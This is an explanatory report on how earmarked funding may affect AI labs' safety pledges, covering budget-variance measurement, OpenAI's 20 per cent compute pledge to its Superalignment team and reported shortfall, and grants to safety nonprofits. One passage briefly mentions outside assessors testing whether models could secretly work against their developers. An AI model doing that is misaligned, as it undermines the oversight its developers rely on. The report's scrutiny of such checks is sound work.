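# How earmarked outside funding affects the safety commitments of AI labs

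## What earmarked funding is and how it could change a safety plan

Earmarked funding is outside money that the recipient may spend only on a named purpose, or that comes with conditions on what the recipient does. For example, a foundation might give a hospital money only for malaria nets, or a government might pay for a specified service. General support, by contrast, is money the recipient may spend as it chooses.

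AI labs, the organisations that develop advanced AI models, take both kinds of money. They also publish safety plans that state which tests they will run, what they will spend and which uses of their models they rule out. The work promised in a plan and the work funded by outside money draw on the same staff, cash and compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, for training and running models). Earmarked money might therefore pull resources away from what the plan promises, or lead the lab to rewrite the plan. It might also have the opposite effect if it is earmarked for safety. No study appears to have measured these effects inside an AI lab, so much of the reasoning has to start from definitions, partial figures and evidence from other fields.

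### Where the money comes from

Charities have the clearest terms for earmarked funding. According to *Managing Restricted Funds*, a Propel Nonprofits guide for such organisations, a donor can attach a time restriction, which lapses after a set period, or a purpose restriction, which the recipient satisfies by carrying out defined activities. A grant with a purpose restriction is the most straightforward kind of earmark, and such grants are common. Inside Philanthropy reports that foundations, companies and governments mostly fund projects and often require paperwork before and after the money is spent, while individual donors mostly give general support.

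Earmarked funding can take forms other than cash. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the chip maker, has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to AI safety researchers in Britain, an average of about $50 million a year. Researchers can't use it to pay salaries, so it is more restricted than a cash grant. It is still partly fungible, because a researcher who had set money aside for chips can now spend that money on something else.

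A government contract earmarks money for specific work, and the lab has to assign staff to build what the buyer specified. The Pentagon signed contracts with four AI labs in 2025. Investment can also be tied to purchases, as when a cloud company or chip maker buys shares in a lab and the lab agrees to buy computing capacity from the investor or its partners. Microsoft and Nvidia made this kind of deal with Anthropic in November 2025. An ordinary share sale is closer to general support. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on the stock market, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. People who buy ordinary shares do not usually attach a purpose to their money, though they do expect a return, which also puts pressure on the lab.

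Loma Linda University's *Managing and Accounting for Donated Funds, Grant Funds and Endowments* explains that nonprofits have to keep restricted funds separate in their accounts so that donors can get reports and auditors can check them. A clean report shows a donor where the grant money went, but not what the recipient then did with its own money.

### What labs promise

A safety framework is a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a lab's models to the tests and safeguards the lab will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Labs also make safety promises jointly. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

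A resource pledge is a public promise of a stated amount or share of money, staff or compute for safety work. The best-known example is OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute. The choice between an amount and a share matters a good deal, as two recent Anthropic pledges show, although neither is a safety budget. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, and it plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approve, as Boston 25 News reported. The $200 million is fixed, but the value of the 5 per cent changes with the share price. Those shares would be worth nearly $50 billion at the valuation of close to $1 trillion that Anthropic reached earlier in 2026.

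Use limits are a lab's stated rules about what its models may not be used for. For instance, Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance was part of its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

Outside money can weaken some of these promises more easily than others. A contract can take up some of the resources a lab has pledged without anyone deciding to break the pledge. Use limits mostly weaken when somebody at the lab agrees to change them or to make an exception. Safety frameworks fall between the two, because the text may stay the same while the people who run the tests spend more of their week on a customer's problem.

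### Four ways money could matter

The most direct way an earmark could change a safety plan is diversion, in which the lab moves staff, chips or money from planned safety work to earmarked work. An investigator would need internal records from before and after the deal to show this: which team each engineer worked for, which jobs ran on which chips, and who ordered the move. A fall in safety headcount after a contract would not prove diversion, since people leave for many reasons. Chips are probably easier to trace than people, because the software that schedules jobs on a computing cluster keeps logs, while a safety researcher who spends two days a week on a client's work may leave no record.

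The resources for a contract can also come from somewhere other than safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving compute from capability research to safety delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while moving it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from, so applying the model to outside contracts is an extrapolation, but a fairly natural one. A lab that serves a big customer with chips from capability research keeps its safety budget intact and slows its own frontier work, which a count of the chips that changed hands wouldn't show.

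Substitution can happen when the earmark is *for* safety. The lab cuts its own safety spending because an outsider now pays for it. Say a lab planned to spend 20 of its own money on safety, a donor gives 10 more, and total safety spending comes to 22. The lab's own contribution has dropped from 20 to 12, so the donor's 10 has raised safety spending by only 2. The lab could still truthfully report that all 10 went to safety. Showing whether this happened requires comparing the lab's own safety spending with what it would have spent without the grant. Nobody can observe the second number, so researchers estimate it from earlier years or from similar recipients, as they have done with earmarked health aid.

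Dilution happens when spending on safety stays level while total spending grows, so safety's share falls. In principle this is the easiest effect to show, because it takes only the total and the safety figure at two points in time, measured using the same definitions. Even those figures are hard to find. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Showing whether that share is falling would take a second estimate, made the same way for a period some months earlier or later.

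Change of terms means that the lab alters the plan itself to win or keep funding. Evidence that the plan changed is often public, since anyone can compare two dated versions of a policy. Showing that funding caused the change also requires a contract clause, a letter, testimony, or at least a funder's public demand followed by the edit it asked for. Timing alone is weak evidence, because labs revise their policies and sign deals often enough for the two to coincide by chance. A lab may also loosen or tighten a rule for other reasons, such as an outdated test or a competitor's move.

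An earmark for safety can work as intended. If the lab in the substitution example had kept spending its own 20, the donor's 10 would have raised the total to 30. How much a gift adds depends on how much of its own spending the recipient can withdraw. Nvidia's British pledge looks fairly well placed in this respect, because most academic researchers do not have $50 million a year of their own chips to cut back on. A large lab with its own safety budget has much more room to substitute. Conditions on payment can also increase safety work, for example if a customer will not pay until the lab has run a particular safety test.

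### Measuring the distance between plan and spending

Governments have had this measurement problem for much longer than AI labs. Budget reliability is how closely actual spending matches the budget announced beforehand, in total and by purpose. The standard way to measure it comes from the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability programme (PEFA), which publishes a handbook for scoring how governments manage public money. PEFA lists grants that development partners give outside the annual budget cycle as one of the things that can make a budget less reliable. A lab that signs a large contract halfway through its year is in roughly the same position as a government that receives one of these grants.

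Comparing the actual total with the planned total is simple enough. The harder measure is composition variance, which picks up movement between purposes after taking out the effect of growth or shrinkage in the whole. It takes three steps:

- Multiply each line of the budget by the actual total over the planned total. The result, the adjusted budget, is what each line would have received if all of them had grown at the same rate.
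- Take the gap between actual spending and the adjusted budget on each line, ignore the sign, and add up the gaps.
- Divide by the actual total.

With $b_i$ for the planned amount on line $i$, $a_i$ for the actual amount, and $B$ and $A$ for the two totals, this is

$$V = \frac{\sum_i \left| a_i - b_i \cdot \frac{A}{B} \right|}{A}$$

PEFA describes the scaling step in words, and the blank calculation sheet in the reporting volume of the handbook, PEFA (2023), has columns for the budget, actual spending, the adjusted budget and the absolute deviation. A completed sheet is the easiest way to confirm the divisor. In Uganda's *PFM Performance Assessment Report* (PFM is public financial management), the absolute deviations for 2018/19 add up to 1,648.7 billion shillings. Dividing this by actual spending of 22,811.4 billion gives the 7.2 per cent the assessors recorded.

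The following year in Uganda shows what the measure captures. Total spending across the listed sectors was about 5 per cent under budget, but security spent 27 per cent more than planned and energy 39 per cent less. Composition variance doubled to 14.5 per cent. Uganda got a C on the PEFA scale, which gives an A for variance below 5 per cent in at least two of the last three years, a B for below 10, a C for below 15, and a D for anything worse.

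Suppose a hypothetical lab plans to spend a total of 100, with 60 for capability research, 20 for safety and 20 for products. During the year it wins a product contract worth 30. It ends up spending 60 on capability research, 18 on safety and 52 on products.

| | Planned | Actual | Adjusted budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 60 | 60 | 78 | −18 |
| Safety | 20 | 18 | 26 | −8 |
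| Products | 20 | 52 | 26 | +26 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 130 | 52 (signs ignored) |

Composition variance is 52 divided by 130, or 40 per cent. A government with that figure in two years out of three would get a D by a wide margin. The variance arises because the three lines changed at different rates. If all three had grown by 30 per cent, it would be zero.

How far the lab fell short on safety depends on whether it had promised an amount or a share. If it had promised an amount, it spent 18 instead of 20, a shortfall of 10 per cent. If it had promised a share, it spent 13.8 per cent of its total instead of 20 per cent, a shortfall of about 31 per cent. To keep the share, it would have had to spend 26, which is 8 more than it did. Of those 8 units, 6 are dilution, because total spending grew and safety spending did not grow with it. The other 2 look like diversion, because product spending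 rose by 32 on a contract that brought in only 30.

The same spending can keep a promised amount but break a promised share, or the reverse. Suppose the lab had held safety at exactly 20 and spent 50 on products. It would have kept a promise to spend 20 on safety but broken a promise to spend 20 per cent, because safety's share would have fallen to 15.4 per cent. If revenue instead collapsed, total spending fell to 80 and safety got 17, the lab would have kept the promised share, with 21 per cent going to safety, but missed the promised amount.

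Safety's share also depends on which spending is counted in the total. Counting only the two research lines, the invented lab planned to give safety 25 per cent (20 of 80) and gave it 23 per cent (18 of 78). That is a shortfall of about 8 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when the share is measured against all spending. Anthropic's 6 per cent also uses a narrower total, research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls on labs to commit 25 per cent of compute to safety (the points come from an index of model capability). The amount of safety compute this would require varies greatly with which compute is included in the total.

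Composition variance is also weak for this purpose because it ignores whether a budget line rose or fell. If the invented lab receives a grant of 30 for safety instead of the product contract, and spends 60, 50 and 20, variance is 37 per cent. It is also 37 per cent if the 30 goes to products and safety stays at 20. PEFA notes that when a government shields some spending from cuts, the shielding shows up as variance. A lab that protected its safety budget through a bad year would therefore score worse than one that cut everything evenly. The measure can show that spending has departed from the plan, but someone then has to check the safety line.

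### What labs do not publish

Outsiders cannot run this calculation on a real lab because the leading labs do not publish their yearly safety budgets or what they actually spend on safety. They also do not publish how many staff or chips serve each contract, and the full terms of their contracts and investments are mostly private. Even an estimate like Anthropic's one-week figure is rare, and it came without a planned figure to compare it with.

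There is no common definition of safety work either. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent in OpenAI's earlier pledge. If a lab counts monitoring as safety compute, its safety share jumps without any additional research experiments, whereas the share stays the same if the lab counts monitoring as part of running models. Both choices seem defensible, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which one the lab made.

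The choice of baseline also matters. PEFA requires spending to be compared with the budget the legislature originally approved, not a supplementary budget from later in the year. A lab should likewise be judged against its original plan. If it lowers its safety target in June and meets the lower target in December, it looks perfectly reliable against the revised plan, which hides the diversion.

Even complete figures would not show why safety spending changed. In the invented example, the contract might not be the reason that safety lost 2 units and products absorbed 2 extra. Perhaps two safety hires fell through in the spring and the lab spent the unused money on products instead. Safety spending would then have been 18 even without the contract. International Budget Partnership's *How Governments Report on and Justify Budget Deviations* (2019) uses official explanations for gaps between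 budgets and spending, which local partners collected from published documents, interviews and information requests. The partners first checked whether each explanation gave a clear causal link to the gap. PEFA encourages its assessors to specify whether an explanation comes from the government or from the assessors themselves. Both precautions would suit AI labs, because the lab's own account of why safety spending changed is usually the only one available.

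Labs also change too fast for simple before-and-after comparisons. A lab that signs a large contract is often raising capital, hiring and buying chips in the same few months, and any of these could shift the safety share on its own. Isolating the contract's effect would require records of which people and resources moved, and when, or a comparable lab that did not sign. Changes to the plan itself are a little easier to study because the old and new wording are both public, though outsiders can't see the negotiation in between.

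## OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it then held to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it closed the team leading that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to that much. This is the best-documented case of a resource pledge and its delivery. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for the compute the team received, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at the company or close to the team.

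### What OpenAI promised, and to whom

OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, which means getting a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team called Superalignment. Chips were central to their plan because they intended to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

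In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured "to date", so the pledge was for a fixed amount rather than a continuing share of its compute. The size of that amount is a little unclear, since "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.

The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" almost at once, writing of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

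OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. At the top of the announcement, it introduced the new team and said the 20 per cent would go "to this effort", which suggests the compute was for that team. Further down, it said the compute was for the research problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Under the second wording, other OpenAI teams could use some of the 20 per cent without breaking the promise, provided their work was about superintelligence. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation.

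### What the team received

Kahn (2024) gave the first detailed account of whether OpenAI kept the pledge in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article based on about six unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team. They said OpenAI gave each team a compute budget, reassessed it every quarter, and let researchers request extra "flex" compute between budget rounds. According to these people, Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20 per cent, and the leadership routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

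The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In May 2024 Sutskever left and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. His posts are valuable because he signed them, but he gave no numbers. The people who discussed the 20 per cent did so anonymously, saying they feared for their jobs or shares. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose vested equity if they criticised the company.

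In April 2026, the New Yorker published a long article on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it actually got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

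The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this explanation for the shortage but, in the passages quoted, does not address the 1 to 2 per cent figure. Altman disputes or does not recall several other events in the article, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* notes that some of the claims are still allegations by former insiders.

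The Fortune and New Yorker investigations agree, but they may not be independent. The team had only about 25 people at the end, so the New Yorker's four sources could well include some of Fortune's six. It still seems very likely that the team got much less than 20 per cent, though the exact figure is less certain.

### What OpenAI told the senators

In a letter of 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Their wording, like much of the coverage, omitted that the pledge was for 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

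Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators at the end of the month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised to keep allocating 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company and that OpenAI had never meant it for a single team. OpenAI does not appear to have given the senators a schedule or told them how much it had allocated so far.

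Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. But "AI safety" is much broader than aligning superintelligence. If research on making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests counts, OpenAI could meet the pledge largely with work it described in 2023 as separate and already under way. The company hasn't published a list of what it counts.

OpenAI seems to have made no later public statement reporting progress on the pledge. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, calls for shared limits on superintelligence and cites the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which OpenAI says came "at a real competitive cost". The document does not mention the 20 per cent or give any other compute share for safety.

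*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 that give four independent assessors access to things such as model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. One assessor, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers, but none of these claims is about how OpenAI divides its compute.

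### How much compute the pledge could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The difference is large when a company is growing fast. OpenAI does not publish its yearly compute, so the table below rests on assumptions:

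- OpenAI's total compute triples every year.
- The total in the first year equals the stock of July 2023, which is set at 100 units.
- One unit of compute is as good as another, whatever the age of the chips.

The percentages are shares of each year's total.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
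| 20 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in year 4 (1, 1, 1 and 17) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 per cent of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The last row does not fit OpenAI's wording, but it is probably what many people had in mind when they heard "20 per cent of compute". Read literally, with the stock used up over four years, the pledge comes to 0.5 per cent of all the compute OpenAI uses in that time. The promise had this dilution built in, because the stock is fixed while OpenAI's total compute grows. Slower growth would reduce the dilution. If compute only doubled each year, the evenly spread version would end at 0.6 per cent in the fourth year, and the pledge would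 come to about 1.3 per cent of the four-year total.

The team lasted about ten months, all in year 1. If it got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, its share was well below 5 per cent and at most a tenth of 20 per cent. But the team would get about that much under the back-loaded reading, which gives OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver the rest. OpenAI could therefore have given the team very little without breaking the literal pledge.

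The New Yorker's figure may also be a percentage of a different total. The pledge was relative to the July 2023 stock, whereas the team's reported share was of "the company's compute", which was presumably growing. If it grew steadily at the tripling rate, OpenAI would have had about 2.5 times its starting compute by May 2024, and 1 to 2 per cent of that would be 2.5 to 5 per cent of the original stock. The upper end would match the evenly spread reading. I would give this possibility little weight if the team's chips were mostly old, since a count of chips would then overstate the processing they could do.

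OpenAI never announced how much of the pledged compute it planned to use each year, so nobody could calculate composition variance for the pledge, even with OpenAI's full records of actual use.

### Whether outside money caused the shortfall

The team was asking for more chips and the leadership was refusing, so a lack of uses for them can't explain the refusals. The team might well have needed time to grow into the full 20 per cent, which The New Yorker valued at potentially more than a billion dollars, or over $40 million for each of the 25 or so people on the team at the end.

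Competition from products is a more plausible explanation. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the researchers' suspicion about the newer hardware is consistent with that. If they were right, OpenAI used chips it had promised to safety for commercial work. But that isn't an effect of earmarks, because ChatGPT's paying customers don't tell OpenAI which team should get the money or the chips.

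Microsoft is the outside funder with the most obvious possible influence. By the end of 2023 it had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI and built the lab's technology into its core businesses, as Bloomberg noted. Microsoft also sold OpenAI computing capacity. Because it expected a return on its investment and relied on OpenAI's models for its own products, it would have had reason to want that capacity used for products. Nobody has published a contract term, a request or an internal message showing that Microsoft asked for compute that would otherwise have gone to Superalignment.

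The better-known figures on OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft are too recent to be evidence about the pledge. Senator Elizabeth Warren cites OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 per cent, but she was writing after September 2025, more than a year after the safety team had gone. Microsoft's money may also have increased the amount of compute pledged, since it presumably helped to pay for the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, of which the pledge was 20 per cent.

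The evidence that Microsoft's money affected a different safety promise is more direct. OpenAI's founding charter had a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which it might stop competing with other companies and work with them instead as very powerful AI came near. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, put keeping this clause at the top of a list of safety demands during an earlier Microsoft deal, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though he says he does not remember the exchange. If the account is right, a provision in a funder's contract undercut a specific safety promise, which is much closer to a change of terms than anything reported about the compute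 pledge.

The compute shortfall looks more like an internal choice. OpenAI's executives decided the allocation each quarter, and the sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its share. In November 2023 he voted to fire Altman, who soon returned, and Sutskever did not come back to work. Five sources said the compute problems got worse after that. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning, in which case the dispute over Altman can't be the original cause.

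After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future models safe. An executive who believed this would have had a reason to refuse Superalignment's requests for compute even if no customer or investor had been waiting for the chips.

These causes can overlap. Managers may have favoured products partly because investors expected growth, even if no investor mentioned safety compute. To separate the two causes, researchers would need the quarterly compute budgets, the refused flex requests and a record of which jobs ran on the chips instead. It would be evidence for an earmark effect if the chips went to a project that an outside contract required, and evidence against a direct effect if they went to training the next general-purpose model.

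The case shows how little an unaudited pledge can guarantee. OpenAI's managers could reset the team's budget every three months, and the public had no figure to check until staff resigned and started talking. The pledge was still useful to OpenAI in the meantime. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". A lab with no earmarked money could break a pledge in the same way, so the shortfall alone is not evidence that earmarks take compute away from safety.

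### How OpenAI scored on its White House commitments

OpenAI looks much better in a study of another set of promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent.

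A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent, and the whole group discussed the rest. The paper gives two different averages for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. It also gives Palantir both zero and full marks on that commitment, and the difference between those scores matches the gap between the averages.

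OpenAI could score highly despite the compute shortfall because the scoring excluded press reports and leaks. Kahn's article therefore could not have lowered its score, even though it came out well before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues chose this rule partly for fairness, since it lets companies control their scores through what they publish. They also acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing any proof.

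The indicators do not measure amounts of compute either. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, and a lab could presumably get it whether it devoted 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent of its compute to safety, as long as it published suitable work. Where the commitments were vague, the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company was also doing things that contradicted them.

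OpenAI did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. This does not confirm the reports about the Superalignment team, because trust and safety teams mostly deal with the misuse of existing products, and 14 of the 16 companies failed to earn the same point.

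Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make precise commitments and publish evidence of what they did, for example in a report six months later. OpenAI's pledge was more precise than most of the White House commitments, since it had a number, a base date and a deadline. If OpenAI had followed the six-month reporting timetable, its first report would have been due in January 2024, about four months before it closed the team.

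## Philanthropic grants to OpenAI and to nonprofit safety labs

Six years before OpenAI made its compute pledge, a foundation tried to improve safety there by giving it $30 million and taking a seat on its board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and could spend the grant as it chose. Smaller nonprofits that do only safety research also depend on grants. Their accounts and tax filings show how much of their funding is restricted and, in some cases, what the restrictions are.

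### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. The foundation's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) sets out the terms and the reasons. In return for the grant, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

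OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed general support and a board seat instead. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good, but it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought planning ten years ahead was very hard, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading lab to paying for any one line of research.

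The $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a condition about who sat on the board, which makes it a hybrid of general support and earmarked funding. OpenAI could have spent all the money on making its models more capable without breaking the terms. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The foundation published no minimum for safety staff or safety spending, so outsiders had no figure to check later.

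People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and said that OpenAI staff had reviewed its explanation of the grant before publication. I trust that explanation more as a record of what the foundation wanted than as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

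### What the grant bought

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the term. One question was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". There is little public evidence on this. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that the board seat was meant to help with governance "at a crucial early time" in OpenAI's development. No public account seems to name a decision that the seat changed, but board discussions are mostly confidential, so Karnofsky may have had influence that outsiders can't see.

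Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the size of Open Philanthropy's grant wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from it, the foundation's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, the foundation gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got over the same length of time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

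Karnofsky acknowledged in the interview that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. If they are right, money that helped OpenAI grow did harm. This objection partly conflicts with Hoffman's, because a sum too small to matter to OpenAI can't have sped it up much. A defender of the grant could also say that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps a little sooner. That would mean the grant did less harm, but it would also suggest that the foundation had little leverage beyond Karnofsky's one vote and his ability to persuade.

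The scheduled payments would have ended by about 2020, so the foundation had none left to withhold from this grant when OpenAI fell short on its compute pledge a few years later.

### How much of a safety lab's money is restricted

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, does technical research on AI safety and runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that funders had committed more than $30 million during 2025. The main funders were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold three large workshops a year instead of two. It did not say how much of the money was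 restricted.

Its tax filing for 2024 does divide the money it held at the end of that year, according to Siviq, a website that republishes US tax data. MIRI's audited accounts make the same division. In the table, the first two MIRI rows come from its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) and the last two from its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes.

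| Lab and year-end | Net assets ($m) | With donor restrictions ($m) | Restricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, 2023 | 6.77 | 1.43 | 21% |
| FAR.AI, 2024 | 22.46 | 14.80 | 66% |
| MIRI, 2022 | 23.76 | 11.58 | 49% |
| MIRI, 2023 | 19.66 | 9.01 | 46% |
| MIRI, 2024 | 15.24 | 6.25 | 41% |
| MIRI, 2025 | 12.37 | 0.20 | 2% |

Until 2025, MIRI's funding was less heavily earmarked than its figures suggest. Of the $6.25 million in restricted funds at the end of 2024, $6.09 million was restricted only by time, not purpose. The other $166,000, about 1 per cent of MIRI's net assets, was for AI Impacts, a research project. At the end of 2025, the restricted balance was small, and nearly all of it was for one research programme.

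During 2025 MIRI released $6.41 million from restrictions. If all the year's new restricted gifts were for named purposes, about $325,000 of this was restricted by purpose, enough to cover 4 per cent of MIRI's spending. The rest was money whose time restrictions had expired. The transfer raised MIRI's unrestricted balance by about $3 million in a year when it spent $3.1 million more than it took in, so a donor who looked only at the unrestricted column would have missed the deficit.

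FAR.AI's 66 per cent could likewise be mostly money for later years or mostly project grants. The tax data give no breakdown, and the funders' names don't settle it either. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which also draws on tax filings, lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI between 2022 and 2025. About four fifths of this came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts from which other donors recommend gifts, so the filings often don't show who chose the recipient.

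Some nonprofits in the field hold no restricted money. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group rather than a lab, had $4.3 million in net assets at the end of 2025, all unrestricted, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026).

### The AI Safety Fund

Among FAR.AI's main funders, the AI Safety Fund gives the most clearly earmarked grants, and some of its money comes from AI labs. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes it as an initiative of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which contributed to the fund, along with several philanthropists.

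In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund invited proposals on AI and cybersecurity. Its *RFP* (2024) limited projects to one year and $600,000, required them to focus on frontier models (the most advanced ones), and listed the kinds of study the fund wanted, such as tests of whether a model can find and exploit new security flaws. This call and others on biosecurity, AI agents and synthetic content led to a later round of 11 grants. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the grants totaled more than $5 million, and the fund had received over 100 proposals. Each grant was for a named project. FAR.AI's, for example, was for measuring a gap between safety and attackers in large language models.

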